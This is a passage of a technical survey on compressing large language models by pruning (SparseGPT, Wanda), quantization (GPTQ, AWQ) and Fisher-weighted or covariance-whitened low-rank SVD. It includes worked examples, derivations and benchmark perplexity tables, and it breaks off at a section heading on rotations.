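$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Deleting the weight on $x_1$ produces a mean squared error of 1 if the weight on $x_2$ stays at $-1$. Adjusting the weight on $x_2$ to $-0.1$ reduces the error to 0.19. The best linear prediction of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is $0.9x_2$, so the adjustment compensates for the part of $x_1$ that $x_2$ can predict, and 0.19 is the variance of the part it cannot. Deleting the remaining weight as well would now add only 0.01 to the error, compared with its unadjusted score of 1.

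*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses the trace formula to compare pruning methods. Pruning by size replaces $A$ with the identity matrix, Wanda keeps only the diagonal of $A$, and SparseGPT uses all of it.

### SparseGPT

Finding the best set of weights to delete from a row and the best values for the rest is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. Even when the weights to delete are already chosen, finding the best values for the remaining weights requires inverting the submatrix of $A$ for those weights. Different rows keep different weights, so a layer with 4,096 outputs would need 4,096 large inversions.

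Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, get around this by working through the columns from left to right and adjusting only the weights to the right of a deleted one. The adjustable columns are then the same for every row, so all rows can share one sequence of inverse matrices. Each inverse follows from the previous one by a single step of Gaussian elimination. The price is that the columns to the left can't help to compensate. The procedure is:

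1. Run calibration text through the model and compute $A$ for the layer. Frantar and Alistarh used 128 segments of 2,048 tokens from a web crawl. Add a small constant to the diagonal, so that the inverse exists, and invert.
2. Take the next 128 columns. Score every weight in them by the cost of deleting it with adjustment, and mark the cheapest ones, for example half of them.
3. Go through these columns in order. Set each marked weight to zero and adjust the weights to its right in the same row.
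4. Return to step 2 for the next 128 columns, scoring the weights at their adjusted values.
5. When the layer is finished, go on to the next layer.

Working in blocks lets the method delete more weights from some columns than from others. Frantar and Alistarh point out that the simpler approach of deleting the same share from every column would work poorly for language models, because a few of the models' input channels are highly sensitive.

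Damage from pruning is usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). SparseGPT took about four hours on one GPU to prune OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights. At 50% sparsity, perplexity fell slightly, from 8.35 to 8.21. Deleting the half of the weights with the smallest magnitudes instead raised it to about 43,000. SparseGPT did more damage to smaller models, raising the perplexity of the 125-million-weight version from 27.66 to 36.85.

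### Wanda

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, drop both the matrix inverse and the adjustment. Their method, Wanda (pruning by weights and activations), scores a weight by

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|,$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of activation $j$ on all $N$ calibration tokens. Since $\|X_j\|^2 = N A_{jj}$, the squared score is $N$ times $W_{ij}^2 A_{jj}$. Wanda therefore ranks the weights of a row exactly as Optimal Brain Damage would if its loss were the layer's output error. The steps are:

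1. Run the calibration text through the model and compute $\|X_j\|$ for each input of the layer.
2. Multiply the absolute value of each weight by the norm for its column.
3. Within each row, sort the scores and set the lowest share to zero.
4. Leave the other weights as they are, and use the pruned layer's outputs when computing the norms for the next layer.

For LLaMA-7B, computing all the scores took half a second, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT. *SparseSwaps* (2025) gives a reason for deleting many weights at once by this score. By the triangle inequality, the norm of the combined error from deleting several weights in the same row is at most the sum of their scores. Deleting the weights with the lowest scores minimizes this upper bound. But the bound can be very loose. In the correlated example, deleting both weights gives a squared error of 0.2, while the bound on the squared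 error is $(1+1)^2 = 4$.

Wanda compares scores within each row. Sun and colleagues got a perplexity of 7.26 on LLaMA-7B this way, and 7.95 when they compared scores across each layer. Comparing within rows also improved pruning by weight size, from 17.29 to 13.41, but they did not see the same benefit in image classifiers. Comparing within rows is a less obvious choice because errors in different rows add up, so minimizing the sum of the errors from removing each weight separately would mean comparing scores across the whole layer.

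One possible explanation is that some outputs matter more than others to the model's predictions. Multiplying the score by the diagonal of the gradient covariance $G$ gives $G_{ii} W_{ij}^2 A_{jj}$. Leaving out $G_{ii}$ changes how weights rank across rows but not within a row, where it is the same for every weight. Comparing weights only within rows therefore protects outputs that have small weights but a large effect later in the network, although it also forces every output to lose the same share of its weights.

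*F-WANDA* (2026) uses the Fisher information to vary how many weights it prunes from each row. On LLaMA-2 models at 50% sparsity, it raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, by 1.6 points over Wanda for the 7B model and 1.4 points for the 13B model. These results come from single runs, so it is unclear how much of the gain would replicate. The extra backward pass makes pruning about 2.4 times slower than with Wanda, but it is still faster than with SparseGPT.

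Lower error inside the network also doesn't guarantee better predictions. *QK-Wanda* (2026) changes how Wanda prunes the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token attends to others. Across 135 comparisons, the change reduced the error in the query-key products 133 times but perplexity on the WikiText-2 benchmark only 103 times. At 80% sparsity, perplexity was worse than Wanda's on all four Llama 3 models tested, even though the query-key error fell on three of them.

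### Why a few large activation channels matter so much

A weight's size alone is a poor guide to its importance in large language models, because the mean squares of a layer's inputs differ widely. Sun and colleagues cite a finding by Dettmers and colleagues that, in models above roughly 6 billion weights, a few channels (coordinates of the activation vector) carry values about 100 times larger than usual. Setting those channels to zero seriously damages the model's predictions. A channel with values 100 times larger has a mean square 10,000 times larger, so a weight of 0.01 on it affects the output as much as a weight of 1 on an ordinary channel.

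A simple control suggests that this explains much of Wanda's advantage. Weights in the same column all multiply the same activation, so if we compare weights only within a column, pruning by size gives the same result as pruning by Wanda's score. Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B this way and got a perplexity of 8.86, compared with 17.29 when comparing size across each layer and 7.26 with Wanda. So a rule that uses no data recovers most of the gain, as long as no channel loses too many of its weights.

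More recent work studies massive activations, which are extreme values that appear in a few channels and often on only a few tokens. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined six models from four families and traced massive activations to one channel entering a particular feed-forward block. When the value in that channel is extreme enough, the block outputs massive activations. They are also hard to remove by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for the information used in the final prediction, and training recreated the outlier inside that channel.

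A massive activation on very few tokens can dominate Wanda's scores, because rare large values can have the same mean square as constant moderate ones. If an activation is 1,000 on one token in 2,000 and 1 on all the others, the weights that multiply it score about 22 times as high as they would if it were always 1.

### How much accuracy survives

Sun and colleagues compared the three methods on the LLaMA models that were standard in 2023. Each method pruned 50% of the weights in every linear layer, and SparseGPT and Wanda used the same calibration text. The table gives perplexity on WikiText.

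| Model | Unpruned | Size | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.77 | 7.54 | 5.31 | 5.24 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.12 | 14.89 | 6.51 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.57 | 6.37 | 5.63 | 5.56 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

Wanda did as well as SparseGPT here, despite ignoring all correlations between inputs. Adding a weight adjustment to Wanda did not help, and raised its perplexity on LLaMA-7B from 7.26 to 7.32. But at 70% sparsity, the same adjustment reduced perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65. When a method deletes more weights, more of the deleted weights have correlated inputs, so there is more to gain from adjusting the remaining weights to compensate.

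Newer comparisons favour SparseGPT more clearly. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) covers Llama 3.1 8B, and *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) covers several models over a range of sparsities. The perplexities below can be compared within a row but not between the two models.

| Model and sparsity | Unpruned | Size | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 50% | 5.84 | 150.89 | 8.76 | 7.80 |
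| Gemma 2 2B, 50% | 8.71 | 54.04 | 13.44 | 13.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 60% | 8.71 | 2,231 | 33.63 | 21.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 70% | 8.71 | 26 million | 212.4 | 65.97 |

The standard errors for Wanda and SparseGPT on Llama 3.1 8B are 0.01, so variation between runs does not explain that gap. Averaged over six benchmarks, the unpruned model scored 61.5%, SparseGPT 53.2%, Wanda 50.8% and pruning by size 38.7%. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) also finds SparseGPT ahead of Wanda on Llama 3.1 70B at 60% sparsity. With calibration text weighted towards mathematics, SparseGPT retained an average of 71.4% across four groups of abilities and Wanda 64.6%. The choice of calibration text also affects these results. At 70% sparsity, neither method leaves a usable Gemma model without further training.

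Pruning by size sometimes beats Wanda. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) write that Wanda consistently does better, and on Llama 3.2 1B at 50% sparsity it gave a perplexity of 53.1, against 2,583 for pruning by size. But in their results for Gemma 3 1B, pruning by size was ahead at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. At 20%, it gave 93.8 and Wanda gave 286. Their size method used one threshold for the whole network, while Wanda removed the same share of weights from every row, so the difference could come from how each method spread the deletions rather than from the activation norms.

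Solving the layer problem more accurately brings modest gains. *OPTIMA* (2025) takes a given set of deletions and uses quadratic programming to find the best values for the remaining weights. In tests on Qwen 2.5 models, with two of every four consecutive weights set to zero, this improved average accuracy in 9 of 15 combinations of model and deletion method. For the 3B model with SparseGPT's deletions, perplexity fell from 14.06 to 13.57.

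Average scores can also hide particular losses. Wanda lowered the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.3% to 49.7%. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found that pruning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests (*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*).

### GPTQ and AWQ

The same statistics are useful for quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler, 2022) came before SparseGPT and provided its column-by-column framework. GPTQ rounds the weights in one column, then adjusts the later columns to compensate, using the inverse of the same matrix $A$. The formula is the same except that the rounding error replaces the deleted weight. In the correlated example, if rounding lowers the weight on $x_1$ by 0.3, raising the weight on $x_2$ by 0.27 cuts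 the squared error from 0.09 to about 0.017. GPTQ can reduce a 175-billion-weight model to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four GPU hours. Frantar and Alistarh also combined the two methods in one pass. On OPT-175B, 50% sparsity with 4-bit weights gave a perplexity of 8.29, compared with 8.68 for 3-bit GPTQ, which takes the same memory.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization), introduced in *AWQ* (2023), uses only the size of the activations in each channel. As *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025) explains, it starts from the observation that protecting 1% of the weights, chosen by activation size, greatly reduces the damage from rounding. AWQ multiplies the column containing those weights by a factor $s > 1$ before rounding and divides the matching activation by $s$, which avoids storing the weights in more bits. This scaling doesn't change the layer's output by itself, but a rounding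 error $\varepsilon$ on the enlarged weight now contributes $\varepsilon^2 A_{jj}/s^2$ to the squared output error instead of $\varepsilon^2 A_{jj}$. The size of $s$ is limited because weights share a rounding scale in groups, of 128 by default according to *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025). If one enlarged weight stretches the range of its group, the others round more coarsely.

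## Low-rank compression with Fisher-weighted and covariance-whitened SVD

Low-rank compression replaces an $m \times n$ weight matrix $W$ with the product of an $m \times k$ matrix and a $k \times n$ matrix. This stores $k(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$, and the layer runs as two smaller layers. Pruning, by contrast, leaves the matrix at its full size with scattered zeros, which give little speedup on ordinary hardware. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, low-rank compression saves space only if the rank $k$ is below 2,048, and removing half the numbers requires a $k$ of 1,024, a quarter of the full rank. The Fisher information and the activation covariance can each be used to choose the rank-$k$ matrix.

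### Why truncation is optimal without data

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into rank-one pieces,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. Each piece takes the component of the input along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. Truncating the SVD means keeping only the first $k$ pieces.

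According to the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of rank $k$ is closer to $W$ in total squared error over the entries, written $\|W - W'\|_F^2$. To see why, note that the rows of any rank-$k$ matrix $W'$ lie in a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions. Let $P$ be the projection onto that subspace. A row of $W'$ can't be closer to the matching row of $W$ than that row's own projection, so

$$\|W - W'\|_F^2 \;\ge\; \|W - WP\|_F^2 \;=\; \sum_i \sigma_i^2 - \sum_i \sigma_i^2 p_i, \qquad p_i = v_i^\top P v_i .$$

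Each $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the $p_i$ sum to at most $k$, so the right-hand side is smallest when $p_i = 1$ for the $k$ largest singular values. This minimum is the sum of the remaining $\sigma_i^2$, which equals the error from truncation.

In the theorem, errors in all entries count equally. Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Compression with Weighted Low-Rank Factorization*, tested whether small singular values are also unimportant for a task. They trained BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights, to rate how similar two sentences are, then sorted each layer's singular values into ten groups by size. Removing the group with the smallest values hurt performance about as much as removing the group with the second-largest values.

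### Fisher-weighted SVD

Hsu and colleagues proposed weighting each entry's squared error by its Fisher information. They used the empirical Fisher, so the weight $\tilde F_{ij}$ is the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}$, and the problem becomes

$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(W') \le k} \; \sum_{i,j} \tilde F_{ij}\,(W_{ij} - W'_{ij})^2 .$$

This problem has no closed-form solution in general. Multiplying each entry by $\sqrt{\tilde F_{ij}}$, truncating the SVD and then dividing each entry by the same factor could undo the compression, because rescaling individual entries can change a matrix's rank. For example, doubling one entry of a 2 × 2 matrix of ones raises its rank from 1 to 2.

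Rescaling a row or column by a nonzero factor doesn't change a matrix's rank, so Fisher-weighted SVD (FWSVD) gives each row a single weight, the sum of the Fisher values in it. It multiplies each row by the square root of its weight, truncates the SVD of the result, and then divides each row by the same factor.

Hsu and colleagues write their matrices with one row per input, so their rows are the columns of $W$ as defined here. For an example with a single token, the squared derivative for $W_{ij}$ is $g_i^2 x_j^2$, and summing over the outputs gives input $j$ the weight

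$$\sum_i \tilde F_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\,\big(\|g\|^2 x_j^2\big).$$

This is the mean square of activation $j$, with each example weighted by its squared gradient. FWSVD therefore accounts for how strong each input is, but not for correlations between inputs or for which outputs matter most.

Hua and colleagues later used numerical optimization to solve the version with one weight per entry. They ran the Adam optimizer until the weighted error fell below that of the closed-form row solution, then switched to plain stochastic gradient descent. Both papers report results for BERT compressed from 109.5 to 66.5 million parameters by keeping a third of the ranks in its transformer layers. The table gives average scores on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

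| Method | No further training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed BERT | 84.1 | – |
| Plain SVD | 42.9 | 80.1 |
| One Fisher weight per row | 59.4 | 82.2 |
| One Fisher weight per entry | 66.9 | 83.1 |

The differences without further training were even larger on a test of recognizing names in text, where plain SVD scored 12.0, SVD with row weights 49.6 and SVD with entry weights 86.3. Fine-tuning removed most of the gap. Hua and colleagues explain a similar narrowing in their other comparisons by the fact that fine-tuning a model compressed with plain SVD also uses the loss.

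### Whitening with the activation covariance

A second approach aims to preserve the layer's output, as Wanda and SparseGPT do. DRONE (2021) minimized output error with low-rank matrices, but Ntovas, Doumanoglou and colleagues note in *Compressing What Matters* (2026) that it had to store the activations themselves, which took a lot of memory. ASVD (2023) multiplies each column of $W$ by the average absolute value of its activation, truncates the SVD of the result, and then divides each column by the same value.

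ASVD's scaling ignores correlations between activations, so its singular values don't measure output error. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, give an example in which discarding a singular value of 0.1 produces an error of 1.1, while discarding one of 0.9 produces only 0.7. Their method, SVD-LLM, uses the full activation covariance. It factors $A$ into $SS^\top$, usually with $S$ triangular (the Cholesky factor). The new coordinates $S^{-1}x$ are white:

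$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(S^{-1} x x^\top S^{-\top}\big) = S^{-1} A\, S^{-\top} = I .$$

To prove that whitening gives the best rank-$k$ layer, start from the trace identity for the average squared output error, with $D = W' - W$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Dx\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(D S S^\top D^\top) = \|DS\|_F^2 = \|WS - W'S\|_F^2 .$$

Since $S$ is invertible, $W'$ has rank at most $k$ exactly when $W'S$ does. The task is therefore to find the closest rank-$k$ matrix to $WS$ with all entries counting equally, and the Eckart–Young theorem says to truncate its SVD. Writing $(WS)_k$ for the truncation, the solution is

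$$W' = (WS)_k\, S^{-1},$$

and its error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values of $WS$. If $A$ has no inverse, a small constant on its diagonal fixes this, as in SparseGPT. Wang and colleagues' own proof only compares different choices of which singular values to discard. Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Sum SVD*, state the result for all matrices of rank $k$.

For example, suppose

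$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

and we want rank 1. Plain SVD keeps the 3 and drops the 1. The dropped weight multiplies an activation with mean square 4, so the average squared error is $1^2 \times 4 = 4$. For the whitened version, $S$ has diagonal entries 0.1 and 2, and $WS$ has 0.3 and 2. Truncation now drops the 0.3, and dividing by $S$ gives back the original weight of 1. The error is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, about 44 times smaller.

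Here $A$ is diagonal, so scaling each column by the root mean square of its activation would work as well as whitening. When inputs are correlated, this scaling can do worse. Suppose $W$ is diagonal with entries 1.1 and 1, and both activations have mean square 1 and correlation 0.9. If their average absolute values are also equal, ASVD, like plain SVD, keeps the 1.1 and drops the 1, for an error of 1. Whitening reduces the error to 0.11, because a single combination of the two inputs predicts most of both outputs.

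### Using the gradient covariance as well

Unlike whitening, K-FAC also weights the layer's outputs, using the gradient covariance $G$. Factor $G$ as $RR^\top$, and the K-FAC expression becomes

$$\operatorname{tr}(G D A D^\top) = \|R^\top D S\|_F^2 .$$

The same proof then applies with a scaling on each side. The best rank-$k$ matrix is

$$W' = R^{-\top} (R^\top W S)_k\, S^{-1},$$

and setting $G$ to the identity brings back SVD-LLM. In the first example, if $G$ is diagonal, dropping the 3 costs $0.09\,G_{11}$ and dropping the 1 costs $4\,G_{22}$. The two-sided method would therefore keep the 3 after all if $G_{11}$ were more than about 44 times $G_{22}$.

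*Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD* (2025) introduced a two-sided version, but estimated its two factors from whole-sequence gradients. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues, 2026) found that this gives poor estimates. An average of outer products of 256 gradients has rank at most 256, but the layer has millions of weights, and in practice the fitted factors were close to singular. Thoma and colleagues instead average $xx^\top$ and $gg^\top$ over individual tokens, so 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens provide about 520,000 samples. This ignores products between the gradients of different tokens in a sequence. On models from the Mistral, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, it improved perplexity by an average of 19% over earlier methods.

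Ntovas and colleagues added FWSVD's weights to whitening in BERT-type models and got lower scores than with whitening alone. If FWSVD's weights are applied to the inputs, one possible reason is that they already include the mean squares of the activations, so those are counted twice. Adding weights that measured the importance of whole neurons often helped.

### Results on LLaMA-7B

Wang and colleagues compared SVD-LLM with three other methods on LLaMA-7B, using 256 samples from WikiText-2 for calibration. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, where the uncompressed model scores 5.68.

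| Weights removed | Plain SVD | FWSVD | ASVD | SVD-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,061 | 1,727 | 11.14 | 7.94 |
| 40% | 52,489 | 18,156 | 1,407 | 13.11 |
| 60% | 105,474 | 32,194 | 57,057 | 42.30 |

At 20% compression, FWSVD reduces the perplexity of plain SVD by a factor of more than ten, but the model is still unusable. Its good results on BERT came after fine-tuning, which these models did not receive. SVD-LLM also had lower perplexity than ASVD at this ratio on OPT-6.7B (16.04 against 82) and Mistral-7B (10.21 against 13.72). It compressed LLaMA-7B in 15 minutes, while ASVD took about 5.5 hours.

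Some of SVD-LLM's advantage at 20% may be specific to text like its calibration set. On C4, a collection of web text, its perplexity was barely lower than ASVD's (15.84 versus 15.93). At 40%, the gap on C4 was large (49.83 versus 1,109).

Low-rank compression also degrades a model more than pruning does for the same number of weights removed. With half the weights removed from LLaMA-7B, perplexity is 23.97 with SVD-LLM and 7.26 with Wanda, which sets individual weights to zero. Pruning can remove any entries of a matrix, but replacing a square matrix with two low-rank factors that have half as many weights in total reduces its rank by three quarters.

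### Errors that a single layer's output does not show

SVD-LLM minimizes the output error of each layer separately and removes the same share of weights from every layer. But the same output error can harm the model much more in one layer than in another. *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) chooses a separate compression ratio for each matrix based on its predicted output error. Abbasi and colleagues argue that output error is the wrong measure for comparing layers, and use the loss instead.

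Zero Sum SVD starts with the same whitened decomposition. It uses the average gradient of the calibration loss to predict how much removing each singular value would raise or lower that loss. Within each matrix, it removes singular values from smallest to largest. Across matrices, it alternates between removals predicted to raise the loss and removals predicted to lower it, so that the running total of predicted changes stays near zero. It also gives priority to removals with small predicted effects, so matrices whose singular values have little effect on the loss lose more rank.

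Abbasi and colleagues tested other ways of choosing between matrices, with 40% of LLaMA-7B's weights removed. Always discarding the smallest remaining singular value in the whole model gave a perplexity of 32,750. Discarding the piece with the smallest predicted effect on the loss, in either direction, gave 12.0, and the zero-sum rule gave 11.4. This suggests that whitened singular values work well for ranking pieces within a layer but very badly for comparing pieces from different layers. Always discarding the piece with the most negative predicted change in loss, which should have reduced the loss, gave a perplexity of about 369,000. A linear prediction is only reliable for small changes, so choosing the largest predicted improvements tends to select the pieces whose predictions are most wrong.

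They also tried the diagonal Fisher in place of the average gradient. It did slightly worse, with a perplexity of 11.98 against 11.44 at 40% and 46.32 against 45.17 at 60%. They suggest that it did worse because it omits the off-diagonal entries, and that a Kronecker-factored version could do better.

Another problem is that compressing early layers changes the inputs to later ones, so the original $A$ no longer describes them. Sinha and Fleuret (2026), in *AA-SVD*, derive a correction. Let $x'$ be the input that a layer receives once the earlier layers are compressed, and choose $W'$ to minimize $\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx - W'x'\|^2$, so that the layer reproduces the original output from the altered input. Write $A' = \mathbb{E}\,(x'x'^\top) = S'S'^\top$ and $C = \mathbb{E}\,(x x'^\top)$. Without a limit on rank, the best matrix is the ordinary least-squares solution $W_* = WCA'^{-1}$. What it fails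 to predict is uncorrelated with $x'$, so the error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx - W'x'\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|Wx - W_*x'\|^2 + \|(W_* - W')S'\|_F^2 .$$

Only the second part depends on $W'$, and truncating the SVD of $W_*S'$ minimizes it. The calculation still needs only averages of products, although one of them now pairs activations from two versions of the model.

This correction mattered less than a second step. After compressing all the layers in a transformer block (one attention module and one feed-forward module), Sinha and Fleuret trained the small matrices together to reproduce the block's original output on the calibration text. They measured the two effects separately in an ablation on LLaMA-7B, again using WikiText-2 perplexity.

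| Error minimized in each layer | 20% removed | 20%, with block training | 40% removed | 40%, with block training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only (plain SVD) | about 20,000 | 7.35 | about 500,000 | 10.93 |
| Output on original inputs | 7.89 | 6.89 | 13.11 | 8.35 |
| Output on altered inputs | 8.22 | 7.28 | 14.87 | 8.54 |
| Original output from altered inputs | 7.68 | 7.08 | 12.19 | 8.52 |

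Correcting for altered inputs helps a little without block training and not at all with it, so the final AA-SVD method goes back to the original inputs. Block training makes even plain SVD usable. It also brings back per-input analysis, because a block contains nonlinear operations. Averages of squares and products therefore don't determine its output error, and training has to run actual inputs through it.

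*SVD-Surgeon* (Safari and Hutter, 2026) also recovers some of the lost accuracy, but without such training. It applies Optimal Brain Surgeon to the singular values, adjusting the ones that remain to compensate for those removed. It uses the empirical Fisher matrix for these values, including its off-diagonal entries, which is feasible because a layer has at most a few thousand singular values. On OPT-6.7B with 60% of the weights removed, the adjustment cut SVD-LLM's perplexity from 53.23 to 23.76. Also using the Fisher matrix to choose which values to remove lowered it only slightly further, to 23.39. With 20% of the weights removed, the adjustment made almost no difference (12.05 before and 12.00 after).

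Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *LACE-SVD*, measure how much the loss rises when they compress each layer alone, and use this to set each layer's rank. Their method compresses the middle layers most and protects those near the beginning and end. The papers on these methods report results for the same model, test text and compression ratios, so their perplexities can be compared directly.

| Method, LLaMA-7B | 20% removed | 40% removed | 60% removed |
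|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-LLM | 7.94 | 13.11 | 53.74 |
| Zero Sum SVD | 6.74 | 11.44 | 45.17 |
| Zero Sum SVD, five correction rounds | 6.43 | 9.45 | 20.41 |
| LACE-SVD | – | – | 32.57 |
| AA-SVD | 6.89 | 8.35 | 13.67 |

The later papers report 53.74 for SVD-LLM at 60%, while the 2024 version of the SVD-LLM paper reports 42.30. The correction rounds in Zero Sum SVD use the loss gradient to adjust the truncated weights, then truncate again. They give the best result at 20%, but AA-SVD does better at 40% and 60%.

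Perplexity makes the heavily compressed models look better than they are. At 60%, AA-SVD averages 37% on seven reasoning tests, compared with 55% for the uncompressed model. The ASVD model is broken, with a perplexity of 57,057, but it still averages 29%, mostly by guessing. AA-SVD therefore keeps less than a third of the uncompressed model's lead over ASVD.

*WSVD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that FWSVD avoided, in which every entry has its own Fisher weight. The paper compresses models that process both images and text. It found that an ordinary low-rank version of the attention matrices can run slower than the original, because each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel) has to load the same large intermediate result from memory. WSVD gives each head its own small decomposition, which reduces memory traffic but increases the approximation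 error. To compensate, it trains each pair of small matrices to minimize the squared error, weighted entry by entry with the diagonal Fisher. The paper reports generating text more than 1.8 times as fast while preserving accuracy.

### What the singular directions represent

The whitened decomposition has a simple interpretation in terms of the layer's output $s = Wx$. Multiplying $WS$ by its own transpose gives

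$$(WS)(WS)^\top = W A W^\top = \mathbb{E}\,(s s^\top).$$

The directions $u_i$ are therefore the principal components of the output (without subtracting the mean), and $\sigma_i^2$ is the average squared output along $u_i$ on the calibration set. Truncation keeps the $k$ directions with the largest $\sigma_i^2$. If these directions are the columns of $U_k$, the compressed matrix is $U_k U_k^\top W$, which applies the original layer and then projects its output onto their span.

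Each direction need not correspond to a separate mechanism with one identifiable purpose, because the decomposition always returns perpendicular directions in order of energy, whatever the layer computes. Suppose a layer outputs a unit vector $a$ when the text is in French and another unit vector $b$ when it is computer code, equally often and never both at once. If $a$ and $b$ are at an angle of 60 degrees, the principal directions are $a + b$ and $a - b$, and neither corresponds to French or to code. The first carries three times as much energy as the second, so a rank-1 truncation keeps $a + b$. Both kinds of text then produce the same output, so later layers can no longer use it to distinguish them.

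The directions also depend on the calibration text, but only through $A$, so they can be the same even for inputs that the layer responds to quite differently.

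## A rescaled ReLU network and the scores that survive it

Different sets of weights can compute the same function. Replacing one such set with another is a reparametrization, which changes the weights' coordinates or scale but not the network's predictions. If a reparametrization changes an importance score, the score depends partly on which of these equivalent sets of weights the network uses.

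### Two weights and one function

A network with one hidden ReLU unit and two weights is enough to show the problem:

$$f(x) = w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 x).$$

Let $x$ always be positive, with mean square 1, and let the network predict a normal distribution with mean $f(x)$ and variance 1. When $w_1$ is positive, $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$, so the prediction depends only on the product of the weights. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ give the same prediction for every input.

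With this kind of output, the Fisher matrix is the average outer product of the gradient of $f$. The two derivatives are $w_2 x$ and $w_1 x$, so

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & w_1 w_2 \\ w_1 w_2 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Score | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Fisher diagonal | 1 and 1 | 0.01 and 100 |
| Squared weight times Fisher | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

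Deleting either weight in the rescaled network makes the output zero, so the two weights are equally important. But pruning by size would start with the second weight, and pruning by the Fisher diagonal would start with the first. The product of squared weight and Fisher value is the same for both, and half of it, 0.5, is exactly the KL divergence that deleting either weight causes.

The same rescaling works for any hidden ReLU unit, because $\mathrm{relu}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$ for positive $c$. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's function unchanged. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this argument against the idea that networks generalize better when training ends at a flat minimum, where the loss has low curvature. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in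 *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, summarize the objection that rescaling can make the trace of the Hessian, a common measure of sharpness, arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. If the small network above fits its data perfectly, its Hessian equals $F$, and rescaling raises the trace from 2 to 100.01.

### How the Fisher matrix transforms

Let $\theta' = \varphi(\theta)$ be new coordinates for the weights, where $\varphi$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, and let $T$ be its matrix of derivatives, $T_{ij} = \partial\theta'_i/\partial\theta_j$. A small change $d$ in the old coordinates is $d' = Td$ in the new ones. By the chain rule, the gradient of the log-probability transforms the opposite way:

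$$\nabla' \log p = T^{-\top}\, \nabla \log p .$$

Taking the outer product and averaging gives the transformation law of the Fisher matrix,

$$F' = T^{-\top} F\, T^{-1},$$

and the factors of $T$ cancel in the quadratic form:

$$d'^\top F' d' = d^\top T^\top\, T^{-\top} F\, T^{-1}\, T d = d^\top F d .$$

In the example, $T$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1. Deleting the first weight changes it by $-1$ before the rescaling and by $-10$ after, and $(-1)^2 \times 1 = (-10)^2 \times 0.01$.

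This result uses the whole matrix. Suppose we use only the diagonal, and $T$ is itself diagonal with entries $t_i$, so it scales each weight separately. Then $F'_{ii} = F_{ii}/t_i^2$ and the squared weight is multiplied by $t_i^2$, so their product stays the same, as does the penalty in elastic weight consolidation. If $T$ mixes coordinates, as a rotation does, the new diagonal depends on the old off-diagonal entries and the factors no longer cancel.

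### Rotations in transformers

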